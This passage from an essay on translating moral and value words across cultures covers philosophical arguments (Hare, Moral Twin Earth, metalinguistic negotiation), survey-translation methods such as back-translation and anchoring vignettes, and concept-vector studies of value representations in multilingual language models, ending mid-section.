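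For that, a mapping has to include the relations between concepts as well as the cases. Kuhn wrote that two people can share a vocabulary they learned from different examples, just as two maps of the United States can use different coordinates, provided that both preserve the relative distances between cities. Structural alignment searches for such preserved distances. If two theories are incommensurable in Kuhn's sense, some of the distances should differ, and any mismatch left in the best alignment might help locate the problem.

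MacIntyre's argument is more troublesome, because a translation can score perfectly and still fail. Doire Columcille and Londonderry refer to the same place, so a comparison of cases would give an overlap of 1. The distances between words might reveal the difference if people who use one name also use other words that users of the other name avoid. Otherwise, researchers would have to record separately what speakers commit themselves to when they choose a word.

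Davidson's point about beliefs and concepts is a problem for any mapping that claims to tell the two apart. Researchers can respond by measuring beliefs separately, as Buchtel and colleagues did when they asked how harmful each act was. This helps only if people understand the added question the same way. That seems fairly safe to assume for harm but not for incivility, where different answers could again reflect either different meanings of the word or different beliefs, as Davidson would expect. In practice, an interpreter may not need to know which, since a mapping can predict what people will say about an act either way.

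If both villages have judged the same hundred acts, we can compare their scores even if the acts have nothing else in common. McDowell's argument raises a difficulty only for acts they have not yet judged.

### Testing the outsider claim

An experiment could test McDowell's claim by teaching Weston's word for "unfair" to people from Easton. One group would study old cases, described without value words, along with Weston's verdict on each. A second group would study the same cases and verdicts but also hear a short explanation of what the word is for, which is to protest when somebody gets less than their need or standing entitles them to. Both groups would then predict Weston's verdicts on new cases.

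The new cases would have to look different from the old ones. If the list contains an old woman who waits behind children at a baker's stall, anyone can guess the verdict on an old man who does the same at a butcher's. A better test would be a widow whose hosts seat her by the door at a wedding.

The length of the list matters too, because McDowell's claim is about lists of any length. Suppose that a typical Weston villager agrees with the majority on 90 per cent of the new cases, and that someone who always gave the more common answer would be right on 60 per cent. If the first group scores 65 per cent after studying 50 cases and only 67 per cent after 500, that supports the claim, especially if the second group scores 85. If the first group reaches 85 per cent with the longer list, the acts have a pattern that an outsider can learn without being told the point. That would not quite refute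 McDowell, since the group might have worked out the point for themselves. Asking them to explain their answers would help to show whether they had.

Testing the strong claim, that outsiders must share the insiders' values, requires a different comparison. Researchers could ask people in the second group whether they approve of Weston's way of judging people by need and standing. If those who object to it predict as well as those who admire it, sharing the values is unnecessary.

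The case descriptions are the weak point of any such experiment. A Weston villager who writes them will mention that the woman is old but not the colour of her coat, so a careful reader will learn that age matters. The first group would then receive part of the explanation meant only for the second. Films of the events would reveal less, although the person filming would still have to choose what to show.

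## Can words that apply to different things mean the same?

MacIntyre's two names apply to the same Irish town, yet he denied that either translates the other. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare described the opposite case, in which two words apply to very different people but, he thought, have the same meaning. If he was right, a translator who compares only what the words apply to will sometimes reject a correct translation.

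### The missionary and the islanders

Hare built an argument on the story of a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The islanders have a general word for commending people and actions, so the missionary translates it as "good." But they apply their word to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average, while he applies "good" to the meek and gentle. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) point out in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that the story draws on a harmful stereotype of native peoples, but philosophers still discuss it because of Hare's argument.

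In Hare's example, a missionary meets islanders who apply their word for "good" to people who collect many scalps. When he calls a gentle man good, they understand that he is commending him, and only his choice of person surprises them. If a word's meaning depended on what people apply it to, Hare argued, "good" would mean something like "doing no murder" in the missionary's English and "collecting many scalps" in the islanders' language. The missionary could say that scalp-collectors are not good, the islanders could say that they are, and both would be right. Hare thought this was plainly wrong, since the two sides disagree about how to live. He concluded that the words share a meaning, which lies in the attitude people express by using them.

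An overlap score for the two words would be close to 0. Matching words only by the cases they apply to might pair the missionary's "good" with the islanders' word for weaklings.

### Moral Twin Earth

About forty years later, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar story against a newer theory of meaning, which came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work on words like "water". Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam argued that their word differs in meaning from ours, because ours refers to the kind of liquid we have always used it for.

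Some philosophers extended this idea to morality. In their view, "right" refers to whatever natural property of acts regularly leads people to use the word. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of maximising happiness. If that property guides what we praise and blame, then "right" refers to it, even if we don't realise it.

Horgan and Timmons therefore imagined a Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, much as we do, but a different property guides their use of these words. Suppose people on Earth call an act right when it produces the most happiness, and people on Moral Twin Earth call it right when it obeys strict rules, such as a rule against lying. Travellers from Earth tell their hosts on Moral Twin Earth that a lie which makes everybody happier is right, and the hosts reply that it is wrong.

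If "right" worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things, and each could be correct. Horgan and Timmons find it far more natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is right. They conclude that the two peoples' words have the same meaning, so the property that guides people's use of a moral word cannot determine its meaning.

Rubin discusses one reply in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), which is to accept the odd result and deny that the two peoples really disagree. David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the story leaves out too much and loses its force once somebody fills in the details. For example, it matters whether the two peoples would still give different verdicts after a century of discussion. If they would come to agree, perhaps the same property guided the use of both words from the start, but if they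 never would, it is less obvious that they are talking about the same thing.

### Who can judge an invented language?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, accepts for the sake of argument that readers react as Horgan and Timmons expect, but denies that the reaction is evidence about meaning. Putnam asked English speakers whether their own word applies to a new liquid, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether one of their words means the same as a word in a language that nobody speaks. People can talk competently about elms without being able to tell, from a description of how some unknown people use a word, whether it means "elm". Dowell sees no reason why "right" should be different.

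Her evidence is how children learn words. The average child learns about sixty thousand by the end of high school, many from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted child who lives by the ocean may recognise it by sight, yet they can use the word to talk to each other. Children also learn moral words early. If knowing the word "right" included knowing which foreign words match it, these children would need the skills of a linguist studying an unknown language.

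Dowell also objects that Horgan and Timmons describe the people of Moral Twin Earth as using the terms "good" and "right". A reader who takes this literally has already learned that the words are the same. Dowell rewrites the story using "G" and "R" for the foreign words, and notes that Hare's story has a similar flaw.

Her objection is a convincing reason not to treat a reader's reaction as proof, but it matters less for real translation, where interpreters have heard people use both words. Even that experience doesn't guarantee an accurate translation, as the bilingual students who matched "immoral" with "bu daode" showed.

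As an alternative, Dowell borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of ordinary descriptive words. On her account, a word's meaning includes its function, roughly the effect that keeps people using it. Many words also have an extension, the things they must correspond to when they work in the normal way. Millikan compares words to the tail splashes beavers use to signal danger. Other beavers take cover when they hear a splash, and the signal survives because it sometimes corresponds to real danger, although most splashes are false alarms. If moral words work like this, two words match fully only if they have the same function and the same extension. The missionary's translation would then match the function but not the extension.

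### Arguing over a word without sharing it

Hare, Horgan and Timmons all infer a shared meaning from a real disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. They describe two employees of a catering company, one British and one American, who are writing a menu. The Briton says the burgers come with chips, and the American says they don't. Both know what is on the plate, and "chips" has different meanings in their dialects, but they still disagree about what the menu should say.

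Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. Each person uses a word in their own way and so presses the other to use it that way too. The traveller who calls the happy lie "right" may be doing the same. She wants the concept of maximising happiness to guide how people treat each other and what they hold each other responsible for, while her hosts want a different concept to do so. These demands conflict even if the two words differ in meaning. They also conflicted before the two peoples met, since each already had a view about which concept should guide these practices.

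This explains why people may refuse Chalmers's suggestion to stop using a disputed word. Suppose two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations in counting severe suffering as torture when it is inflicted to punish a person or obtain information. The other follows a former standard of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. They could drop the word and describe what happens to the prisoner. But people treat an act differently once they accept that it is torture, so whoever gives up the word loses a way of influencing them. Someone at the baker's stall may likewise insist on "unfair" because that word makes a queue-jumper apologise.

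The account works less well for the most basic value words. Plunkett and Sundell have to describe the dispute on Moral Twin Earth as a disagreement about which concept *should* guide action. If the two peoples also have different concepts of "should", this description no longer identifies what they disagree about. Plunkett and Sundell accept that disagreements about such words might require a shared meaning, though they note that philosophers have not settled which value words are basic.

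In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast agrees that some disputes about values are negotiations over words, but he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they start from a word's existing social role. He proposes that speakers share a core meaning, based mainly on their need to coordinate their actions, and that a value word also has a second kind of meaning.

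A translator can leave this dispute open, because Horgan and Timmons and their critics can all accept that the two words have the same function. They disagree about whether that function is part of the words' meaning. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) adds that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knew all the facts about both peoples' concepts would still have to decide which concepts to act on.

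### Two partners for one word

This job is what earlier sections called a word's action-guiding role. In the example of Easton and Weston, matching words by role can lead to different translations than matching them by cases. Suppose each village has two words of complaint. In Easton, the word for ignoring the order of arrival is a serious accusation, and the word for ignoring somebody's need is a mild grumble. In Weston, it is the other way round.

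| | Ignoring the order of arrival | Ignoring somebody's need |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious accusation** | Easton's "unfair" | Weston's "unfair" |
| **Mild complaint** | Weston's other word | Easton's other word |

The dictionary pairs the two words in the top row, which have the same role. A program that compares cases would pair the words in each column. Both methods pair every word, but never with the same partner.

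Each translation misleads people differently. Suppose a woman from Easton accuses a man who walked to the front of the queue. If the interpreter uses the dictionary's word, the Weston listeners will realise that she wants an apology but look for the needy person he neglected. If the interpreter uses Weston's other word, they will know what he did but wonder why she is making a fuss. The interpreter would do better to say that he went ahead of people who arrived first, which is a serious offence in Easton.

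A mapping should therefore keep two scores for each pair of words instead of averaging them. In this example, an average would give all four pairs about the same middling score and hide the only information the interpreter needs.

Researchers can measure part of a word's role by asking what normally happens after somebody uses it. Suppose that 85 per cent of people in Easton expect an apology after an accusation of "unfair". If 80 per cent in Weston expect one after the dictionary's equivalent and 15 per cent after the other word, the dictionary's equivalent is the better match for role. But a role has other parts too, and two accusations may be equally serious even though anyone can make one and only elders can make the other. The answers may also differ because people in one village apologise more readily for everything. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each word with others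 in the same village.

The figures for "immoral" and "bu daode" compare only the cases each word is applied to. Before deciding how much the words differ in meaning, a translator would also want to know whether a person called "bu daode" loses friends, gets a scolding or merely feels embarrassed.

### Human rights and dharma

The philosopher Raimon Panikkar made matching by role a general method for comparing cultures. In *Is the Notion of Human Rights a Western Concept?*, he recalls once being asked for the Sanskrit equivalents of 25 key Latin words. He declined, because the ideas that underlie one culture need not underlie another. He looked instead for what he called homeomorphic equivalents, concepts that perform corresponding functions in two traditions. His example is God and Brahman, the ultimate reality in much Hindu thought. He thought each has a similar function in its own tradition,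 though he did not consider them exactly equivalent.

Panikkar preferred to begin by asking what human rights are for and how another culture meets the same need. He considered it a mistake to start with whether that culture has the notion of human rights, since this assumes that nothing else could protect human dignity. If human rights are for securing a just social order, a traditional Confucian might point to "li", or ritual propriety. For India, Panikkar turned to dharma, a Sanskrit word whose many senses include duty, law, righteous conduct and the order that sustains the world.

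He did not expect such concepts to apply to the same cases. He thought the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 treats people mainly as individuals who need protection from society and the state. Many other traditions, he argued, see a person as inseparable from parents, children and ancestors. He compared the individual to a knot and the person to the net around it. In one of his stories, a Catholic missionary tells members of an Asian tribe that they have the right to decide for themselves whether to become Christians. They answer that they have the right to take this step only if the whole tribe does.

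Even people who agree to look for a counterpart to human rights in dharma may choose different parts of it. Hinduism Today (1996), a magazine, distinguishes universal, social, human and individual dharma, and considers the individual kind the closest to Western human rights. A mapping would then link human rights to one part of dharma and leave the rest unmatched.

A more serious objection is that the match depends on which function the researcher picks. Dharma is a good match if the function of human rights is to uphold a just order, but a poorer one if it is to let individuals refuse what their family, caste or ruler demands, because social dharma includes duties that come with a person's class. Panikkar himself described the Declaration as a corrective to the exclusive rights of groups such as whites, the rich and Brahmans. Someone whose neighbours bar them from a temple because of their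 caste can claim a human right against the custom. They can also argue that true dharma forbids the exclusion, but the neighbours may reply that dharma requires it.

The match also looks weaker in the other direction. A translator looking for an English concept with the same functions as dharma would probably choose "duty", "law" or "moral order" before "human rights".

Matching by role also makes it too easy to find a counterpart. Every lasting society has some way of restraining the powerful and settling quarrels, so a researcher who describes the function of human rights loosely enough will find an equivalent everywhere. For "no counterpart" to be a possible answer, the researcher has to describe the function precisely before looking. For instance, they could ask what one person can appeal to when everyone else in the village is against them. Panikkar held that no question is neutral,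 so he would probably object that this one already takes the individual's side. That would be a fair objection, but a vaguer question would not be neutral either, and it would make the disagreement harder to see.

### Thin words and thick words

Hare's "good" and Horgan and Timmons's "right" are thin words, which describe very little. Matching by role suits them because people can use a thin word for whatever they approve of. If a translator rendered the islanders' word for "good" as "rich in scalps", they would be unable to translate an islander's question about whether collecting scalps is really good. Thick words both evaluate and describe, so the cases to which people apply them matter more in translation. If the islanders used a word as praise but applied it mostly to people who avoid danger, the translator should look for a translation other than "brave".

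In *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, Gert (2006) argues that one extension of Horgan and Timmons's argument does not work for notions such as "harm" and "benefit". An example makes this plausible. Suppose people on another planet have a word for what they warn each other against, and they apply it to being fed, healed and kept warm. We would probably doubt that the word means "harm" before concluding that they had strange views about what harms people.

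Merli proposes that moral judgments could refer to natural properties, as the theory's defenders think, while only the last "ought" before somebody acts expresses an attitude. If he is right, the two peoples' words for "morally right" might differ in meaning, but the peoples would still conflict when they decided what to do. A translator would then match most moral words largely by cases and rely on role only for the words people use to make their final decision.

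Thin words are not always easy to identify. Many Beijing students condemned killing without choosing "bu daode", the dictionary translation of "immoral", to describe it. Both words look thin, but if the students meant that "bu daode" does not apply to killing, and not just that a stronger word would be better, then its meaning includes more than condemnation. Researchers could check this before choosing a method by asking people to name acts they strongly condemn and then say whether the value word applies to each.

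Even for the thinnest words, observers work out a word's role partly from what people apply it to, so role and cases are not fully independent. If the islanders praised only people with an even number of teeth, the missionary could reasonably wonder whether their word meant "good" or "lucky". On Davidson's view, he would have to agree with the islanders about a good deal before he could translate the word at all. Hare's story is easier to accept because the islanders admire boldness and strength, which the missionary can recognise as qualities someone might admire.

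## How can a proposed mapping be checked?

A mapping from Easton's value words to Weston's can seem sensible to the person who built it and still mislead an interpreter. The weakest check is to translate a word into the other language and back, or to ask bilinguals whether two words match. A stricter check is to use the mapping to predict how people in Weston will judge new cases. It is stricter still to require that these predictions be about as accurate as the ones Weston's villagers make about each other. People who have lived in both villages can catch mistakes that all of these checks miss.

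### There and back

In back-translation, one person translates a text and a second person, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Researchers then compare the result with the original, which they can do without knowing the other language. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method is controversial but still recommend it for cross-cultural research.

*Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) uses three German examples to show that back-translation can catch mistakes but can also mislead. In a question about charities, "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a real mistake. "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looks fine, but the translator had used "depressiv", a word that suggests an illness more than a low mood. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or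 a federation", which looks wrong, although the German was acceptable.

*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared back-translation with having native speakers check the translation directly, using a European survey on quality of life. Back-translation produced quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. When other people compared the same original with the same back-translation, they did not consistently find the same flaws.

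Researchers can also calculate how often a word survives the trip. Suppose translators render "fair" by one Weston word 60 per cent of the time and by another 40 per cent of the time. On the way back, the first word becomes "fair" with a weight of 0.8 and the second with a weight of 0.5. The round-trip rate is:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68

The remaining 0.32 goes to other English words, such as "just" or "reasonable". This calculation assumes the second translator sees only the Weston word. If they saw the whole sentence, they might recover "fair" more often.

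A high rate shows only that the two translations reverse each other. If a bad dictionary paired "fair" with Weston's word for "polite" in both directions, the rate would be a perfect 1. Judging by the Hong Kong bilinguals' answers, translating "immoral" into "bu daode" and back would return "immoral" almost every time, even though people apply the two words to different acts. A skilled back-translator may also pass over a wrong term and restore the original wording by guessing what it must have been. *Cognitive testing of the Colon Cancer Screening Behaviours Survey*, a study of an Urdu version of a health questionnaire, gives this as a reason for leaving out back-translation.

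A low rate can be harmless, for instance if "fair" often returns as "just" in sentences where either word would work. The rate also gives no information about Weston words that no translator of "fair" would choose, so researchers need to start some of the round trips from Weston words.

### Verdicts on new cases

A stronger check is to hold back some cases while building the mapping and then use it to predict Weston's verdicts on them. Its predictions should be more accurate than those of simpler methods. One such method is to follow the dictionary and assume that Beijing students will call an act "bu daode" as often as Western students call it "immoral". For the nine acts tabulated earlier from the study by Buchtel and colleagues, that prediction is wrong by 34 percentage points on average. Ignoring the Western answers and guessing the average of the other eight Beijing figures for each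 act gives an average error of only 11 points. The nine acts include some of the largest differences, which favors the cruder guess, but there is still no reason to trust a mapping that can't beat it.

The number of cases also matters, because a mapping that gets 16 of 20 new verdicts right could have a true success rate anywhere between about 58 and 92 per cent. Testing the mapping on a whole kind of case that the builders set aside, such as every dispute about inheritance, is harder than testing it on cases set aside at random. Once the builders have adjusted the mapping to fix its failures, they need new cases to test it again.

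Correct predictions don't guarantee that two words mean the same thing. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. As Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concept Alignment*, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and every sighting would fit both. An interpreter can tolerate that uncertainty. The error is more serious if a mapping predicts perfectly which acts a word covers but misses that the word is a grave accusation, so researchers need to test separately how the word guides action.

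### Mistaking what people see for what they want

Predictions can also go wrong because the observer is mistaken about people's values. *Concept Alignment* gives an example about sharing juice. Young children tend to think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even when the amounts are equal. A child and an adult might both want equal shares and still quarrel over the glasses. An observer who assumed the child understood volume could conclude that the child was greedy.

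*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tests how such mistakes arise when a program infers what people want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

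The researchers turned this into a maze with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks had light blue squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers preferred one goal or the other, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. That made four kinds of walker, and each walked through three mazes. One program inferred only the walker's preferences:

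P(preferences | path) ∝ P(path | preferences) × P(preferences)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program asks how likely the path would be if the walker had certain preferences, and multiplies this by how plausible those preferences were beforehand. A second program inferred the walker's understanding of the maze at the same time:

P(preferences, understanding | path) ∝ P(path | preferences, understanding) × P(preferences, understanding)

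The programs did about equally well with walkers who understood the notches. They differed on a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, and so reached pink only in the one maze out of three where it was reachable without a notch. The first program inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The second correctly inferred pink, because the walker had gone there when no notch was needed.

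Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether they knew about the notches. In the hard case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. The participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and at 0.76 with the first's. Both correlations are based on only four kinds of walker, and the lower one was not reliably different from zero. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but they might not have thought of it unprompted.

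The paper also gives an upper limit on how much the mistake can cost someone who acts on the wrong inference:

loss ≤ γ ÷ (1 − γ)² × largest reward × largest mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between how the world works and how the walker thinks it works. The discount rate, γ, is how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one's. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the first factor from 2 to 90, so misunderstandings can lose the walker a lot of reward when it plans far ahead.

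Overlooking a notch resembles a mistaken belief about the maze more than a different concept of fairness. The researchers also gave the second program the two possible ways of seeing the maze, an advantage that no interpreter has. Rane and colleagues accept that such a fixed list would be inadequate in real settings. Most of the work in translating value words is listing the possible concepts.

Later research has the observer infer separately how well an option accords with each value and how much each value matters to the agent. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one function for each value scores the options, and an agent's value system combines the scores, weighted by each value's importance to that agent. But according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), decisions alone may carry too little information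 about people's evaluative concepts. Someone watching the queue can't tell whether a Weston villager who lets the father go first thinks it fair, or thinks it unfair and doesn't mind.

### How well do neighbours predict each other?

Researchers can learn little from a mapping's mistakes until they know how much people in Weston disagree among themselves. If 70 per cent of them call an act unfair, someone who knows only the village's overall opinion can predict at most 70 per cent of individual answers, and two villagers chosen at random will agree only 58 per cent of the time. A mapping that gets 68 per cent right is close to that 70 per cent limit. For an act that 95 per cent of villagers call unfair, the same 68 per cent would fall far below the limit of 95 per cent.

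The difference between two villages' averages should also be compared with the difference expected by chance. Two random groups of 50 from a village where 70 per cent say "unfair" will differ by about 7 percentage points on average. If Easton and Weston differ by no more than that in samples of this size, researchers have no evidence that the villages differ. Larger samples reduce the chance difference, but not the disagreement among individual villagers.

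Sun and colleagues describe cultural consensus theory, a set of formal models that estimate a group's shared beliefs from its members' answers. The theory assumes that a consensus exists, so researchers should check that assumption before they treat one answer as Weston's. The comparison also becomes easy to pass when a community is deeply divided, because a mapping then has little to predict.

### Rating the same described people

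Ratings can also be hard to compare, because people may use the same scale differently. Sometimes the labels cause the difference. *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a guide to surveys across cultures, cites an analysis of health surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Inconsistent translations of one answer, "fair", had changed the distribution of people's ratings of their own health.

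King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed using anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and then rate several described people on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate the described people should reveal differences in how they use the scale.

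Their example is how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents rate themselves and five described people, all of whom lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who seems about to win, Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile, and Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. The researchers replace each respondent's self-rating with its position relative to the ratings that respondent gave the described people. Using three of them gives seven positions, from below Moses (1) and level with Moses (2) up to above Alison (7). Someone who reports "some say" but gives Jane "little" therefore ranks above someone who reports "a lot" but gives Jane "unlimited".

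King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico to rate how much say they had in government, and to rate fictional characters on the same scale. The raw self-ratings suggested that the Mexicans had less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. But forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses, a character who could not vote. Adjusting each person's self-rating for how they had rated the characters reversed the order of the two countries.

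The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Response consistency:** each person uses the scale in the same way for themselves and for the people described.
- **Vignette equivalence:** apart from random error, everyone perceives each described person as having the same level of what the scale measures, and perceives all the levels as lying on one scale.

The two assumptions behind anchoring vignettes are hard to satisfy, even for health. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* compared older adults' ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some of them. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* adds that the assumptions partly conflict. A detailed vignette helps everyone understand it in the same way, but it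 also makes the person described less like the respondent, who may then judge that person by a different standard.

With value words, villagers would rate a new act alongside several fixed ones, but the two villages may disagree about the fixed acts themselves. In the invented scores from earlier, Easton's word fits the father who passes the queue (0.7) better than the old woman who waits behind children (0.0), while Weston's word fits the old woman (0.8) better than the father (0.1). Stretching a scale can't change the order of the points on it, so no correction will make these ratings agree. King and colleagues treat inconsistent orderings as ties, which is sensible if the respondent made a mistake, but here it would discard the best evidence that the concepts differ.

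People in Weston may also reject the scale itself. They may think that neglecting an old woman and favouring a cousin are different kinds of wrong that can't be ranked on one scale, or that an act either disgraces a family or doesn't. King and colleagues concede that if a variable means completely different things in different cultures, no procedure will make the measurements comparable. Villagers who have to pick a number will probably pick one even if they reject the scale, so the questionnaire should let them refuse and explain why.

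### Review by people at home in both

People who know both communities well can object to problems that scores don't capture, such as a word that sounds childish or insulting. Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend back-translation and prefer a team approach. At least two translators work independently, reviewers discuss the versions with them, and an adjudicator approves the result, which the team then tests on respondents. Starting with two versions helps dispel the idea that only one translation is right.

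The best evidence for this comes from *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (Epstein, Osborne and colleagues, 2015). The study randomly assigned more than 4,000 patients to one of four French versions of an English questionnaire, made with and without back-translation and with and without an expert committee. Fifteen bilingual assessors ranked the committee's versions best, but the patients' answers had much the same statistical properties whichever version they received. Perhaps small errors of style or intensity rarely change an answer, or perhaps the tests, which included measurement invariance, were too insensitive to detect the effect. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, a Swedish study of a questionnaire that measures stigma towards people who apply for disability pensions, also found that its committee caught problems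 of meaning that back-translation had missed.

The Hong Kong bilinguals show that reviewers need more than a pair of words. They should see the mapping's most confident predictions and try to think of acts that would prove it wrong. Some reviewers should have grown up in Easton and others in Weston, because long experience of both villages can blend a person's use of the two words. When reviewers disagree about an act, researchers can ask villagers who speak only one of the languages. A forceful chair can still steer the reviewers' meeting, and Mohler and colleagues warn that translators may hesitate to criticise one another's work.

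### Whose cases, and whose language?

A team from Easton will naturally write cases about queues, turns and broken rules, and might never ask about an old woman whose hosts seat her by the door. Sun and colleagues describe a remedy called the convergence approach, in which researchers from each culture design their own questionnaire and give both to everyone. Each village could write 50 cases and judge all 100. If the mapping predicts Weston's verdicts well on Easton's cases but badly on Weston's own, it captures only the part of Weston's concept that interests Easton.

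A similar bias can enter through a pivot language, which connects languages that have no direct link. English is often the pivot. According to Trust Magazine, the Pew Research Center wrote the questionnaires for its international surveys in English before translating them, and interviewers for one survey in India used 17 languages. A pivot reduces the work, since linking 17 languages directly to one another takes 136 mappings, while linking each of them to English takes at most 17. But if Easton's word and Weston's word both map to the English "unfair", they look equivalent, and the mapping doesn't show that the two communities disagree about the queue.

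Mohler and colleagues advise translating every version from the original, so that a Catalan questionnaire comes from the English and not from the Spanish. This stops errors from spreading between translations. In 1985, Austria reused a German translation with a mistake in a question about demonstrations, and researchers could not compare either country's answers with those from other countries. Even when researchers follow this advice, they can compare Catalan and Spanish speakers only through English. One alternative is decentering, in which researchers revise the original wording as well, until neither language sets the standard. Researchers who can't do that could build direct mappings for a few pairs of languages and check where they differ from the mappings that go through English.

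### Keeping the foreign word

Sometimes every candidate word leads to wrong predictions or keeps drawing objections from reviewers. The translator can then borrow the foreign word, coin a new one or use a descriptive phrase. A coined word can mislead by keeping the associations of its parts, as the Mongolian "yos surtakhuun" did. A descriptive phrase is best for someone who will meet the idea only once, such as a respondent answering a single question or a shopper in the market.

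Borrowing a word is worth the effort when it will come up repeatedly and much depends on it, as in a court case or a book about Weston. The reader then needs a gloss, a short explanation that gives a typical case, a case the reader would get wrong by relying on the dictionary, and what usually follows when somebody uses the word. For Weston's "unfair", it might read: "treating people worse than their need or standing entitles them to, as when an old woman has to wait behind children; it does not cover a father who skips the queue for a sick child; a person accused of it is expected to apologise".

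## Do language models represent value concepts alike across languages?

A multilingual language model has processed text by people who use words such as "unfair", "juste" and "bu daode", so it might contain a mapping between them. Researchers can look for one by comparing the model's internal activity on examples of a concept in different languages. In recent models, this activity is very similar across several widely used languages. But most of the studies use one community's examples or definitions for all the languages, so they don't test whether speakers of those languages apply the concept to the same cases.

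### How to extract a concept vector

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every word or part of a word. A concept vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that separates examples of a concept from non-examples.

To find one, researchers write pairs of texts that differ in the concept. For harmfulness, a pair might be a request for instructions on making a bomb and a request for instructions on making breakfast. They run both texts through the model, record the numbers at the end of each text, and subtract one list from the other. The concept vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

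v = (1/N) × Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the list for the text with the concept and r⁻ is the list for the text without it.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If an unfair act has the list (3, 1) and its fair counterpart has (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0). A second pair, (4, 2) and (2, 4), has a difference of (2, −2). The average of these differences, (2, −1), is the vector for unfairness. To score a new text, researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector and add the results. An unfair act at (5, 3) scores 2 × 5 − 1 × 3 = 7 and a fair act at (4, 2) scores 6, so the unfair act correctly ranks as more unfair.

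These scores vary by degree, like membership scores, but they have no fixed zero. Ranking the two texts in a pair correctly also doesn't show where the concept's boundary lies.

Researchers can compare the vectors for two languages by the angle between them, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They can also test transfer, for example by using a vector made from English texts to rank Finnish ones. Because both vectors come from the same model, researchers don't need to rotate one space to fit another, as they would with separately trained word embeddings.

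### An early study of 16 languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors for commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They translated English datasets for these seven concepts into 15 other languages with Google Translate. The fairness examples came from StereoSet, a collection of sentences about stereotypes, so "fairness" meant something closer to lack of prejudice than to waiting one's turn.

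They tested three families of models trained on different mixtures of languages. Even the smallest model ranked more than 65 per cent of pairs correctly in every language known to be in its training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The table gives the results for the models with about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model family | Training text | Languages whose vectors stood apart | Direction of transfer |
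|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | About 90% English | English | Mostly from English to the others |
| Qwen-chat | Mainly Chinese and English | Chinese and English | Mostly from these two to the others |
| BLOOMZ | More balanced, 30% English | Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa | Both ways, except for languages with very little text |

English stood apart from the other languages in LLaMA2 but not in BLOOMZ. Since English speakers' values don't change with the model, the mix of training text is a better explanation for the separation than anything peculiar to those values.

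Xu and colleagues also found that related languages tended to have similar vectors. Among languages with comparable amounts of training text, the correlation between vector similarity and family relationship ranged from 0.36 to 0.78, depending on the model. When they ignored the amount of text, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.23. Two languages can therefore have dissimilar vectors because training text is scarce or because the languages are distantly related, even if their speakers apply a value word to the same acts.

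### What newer models show

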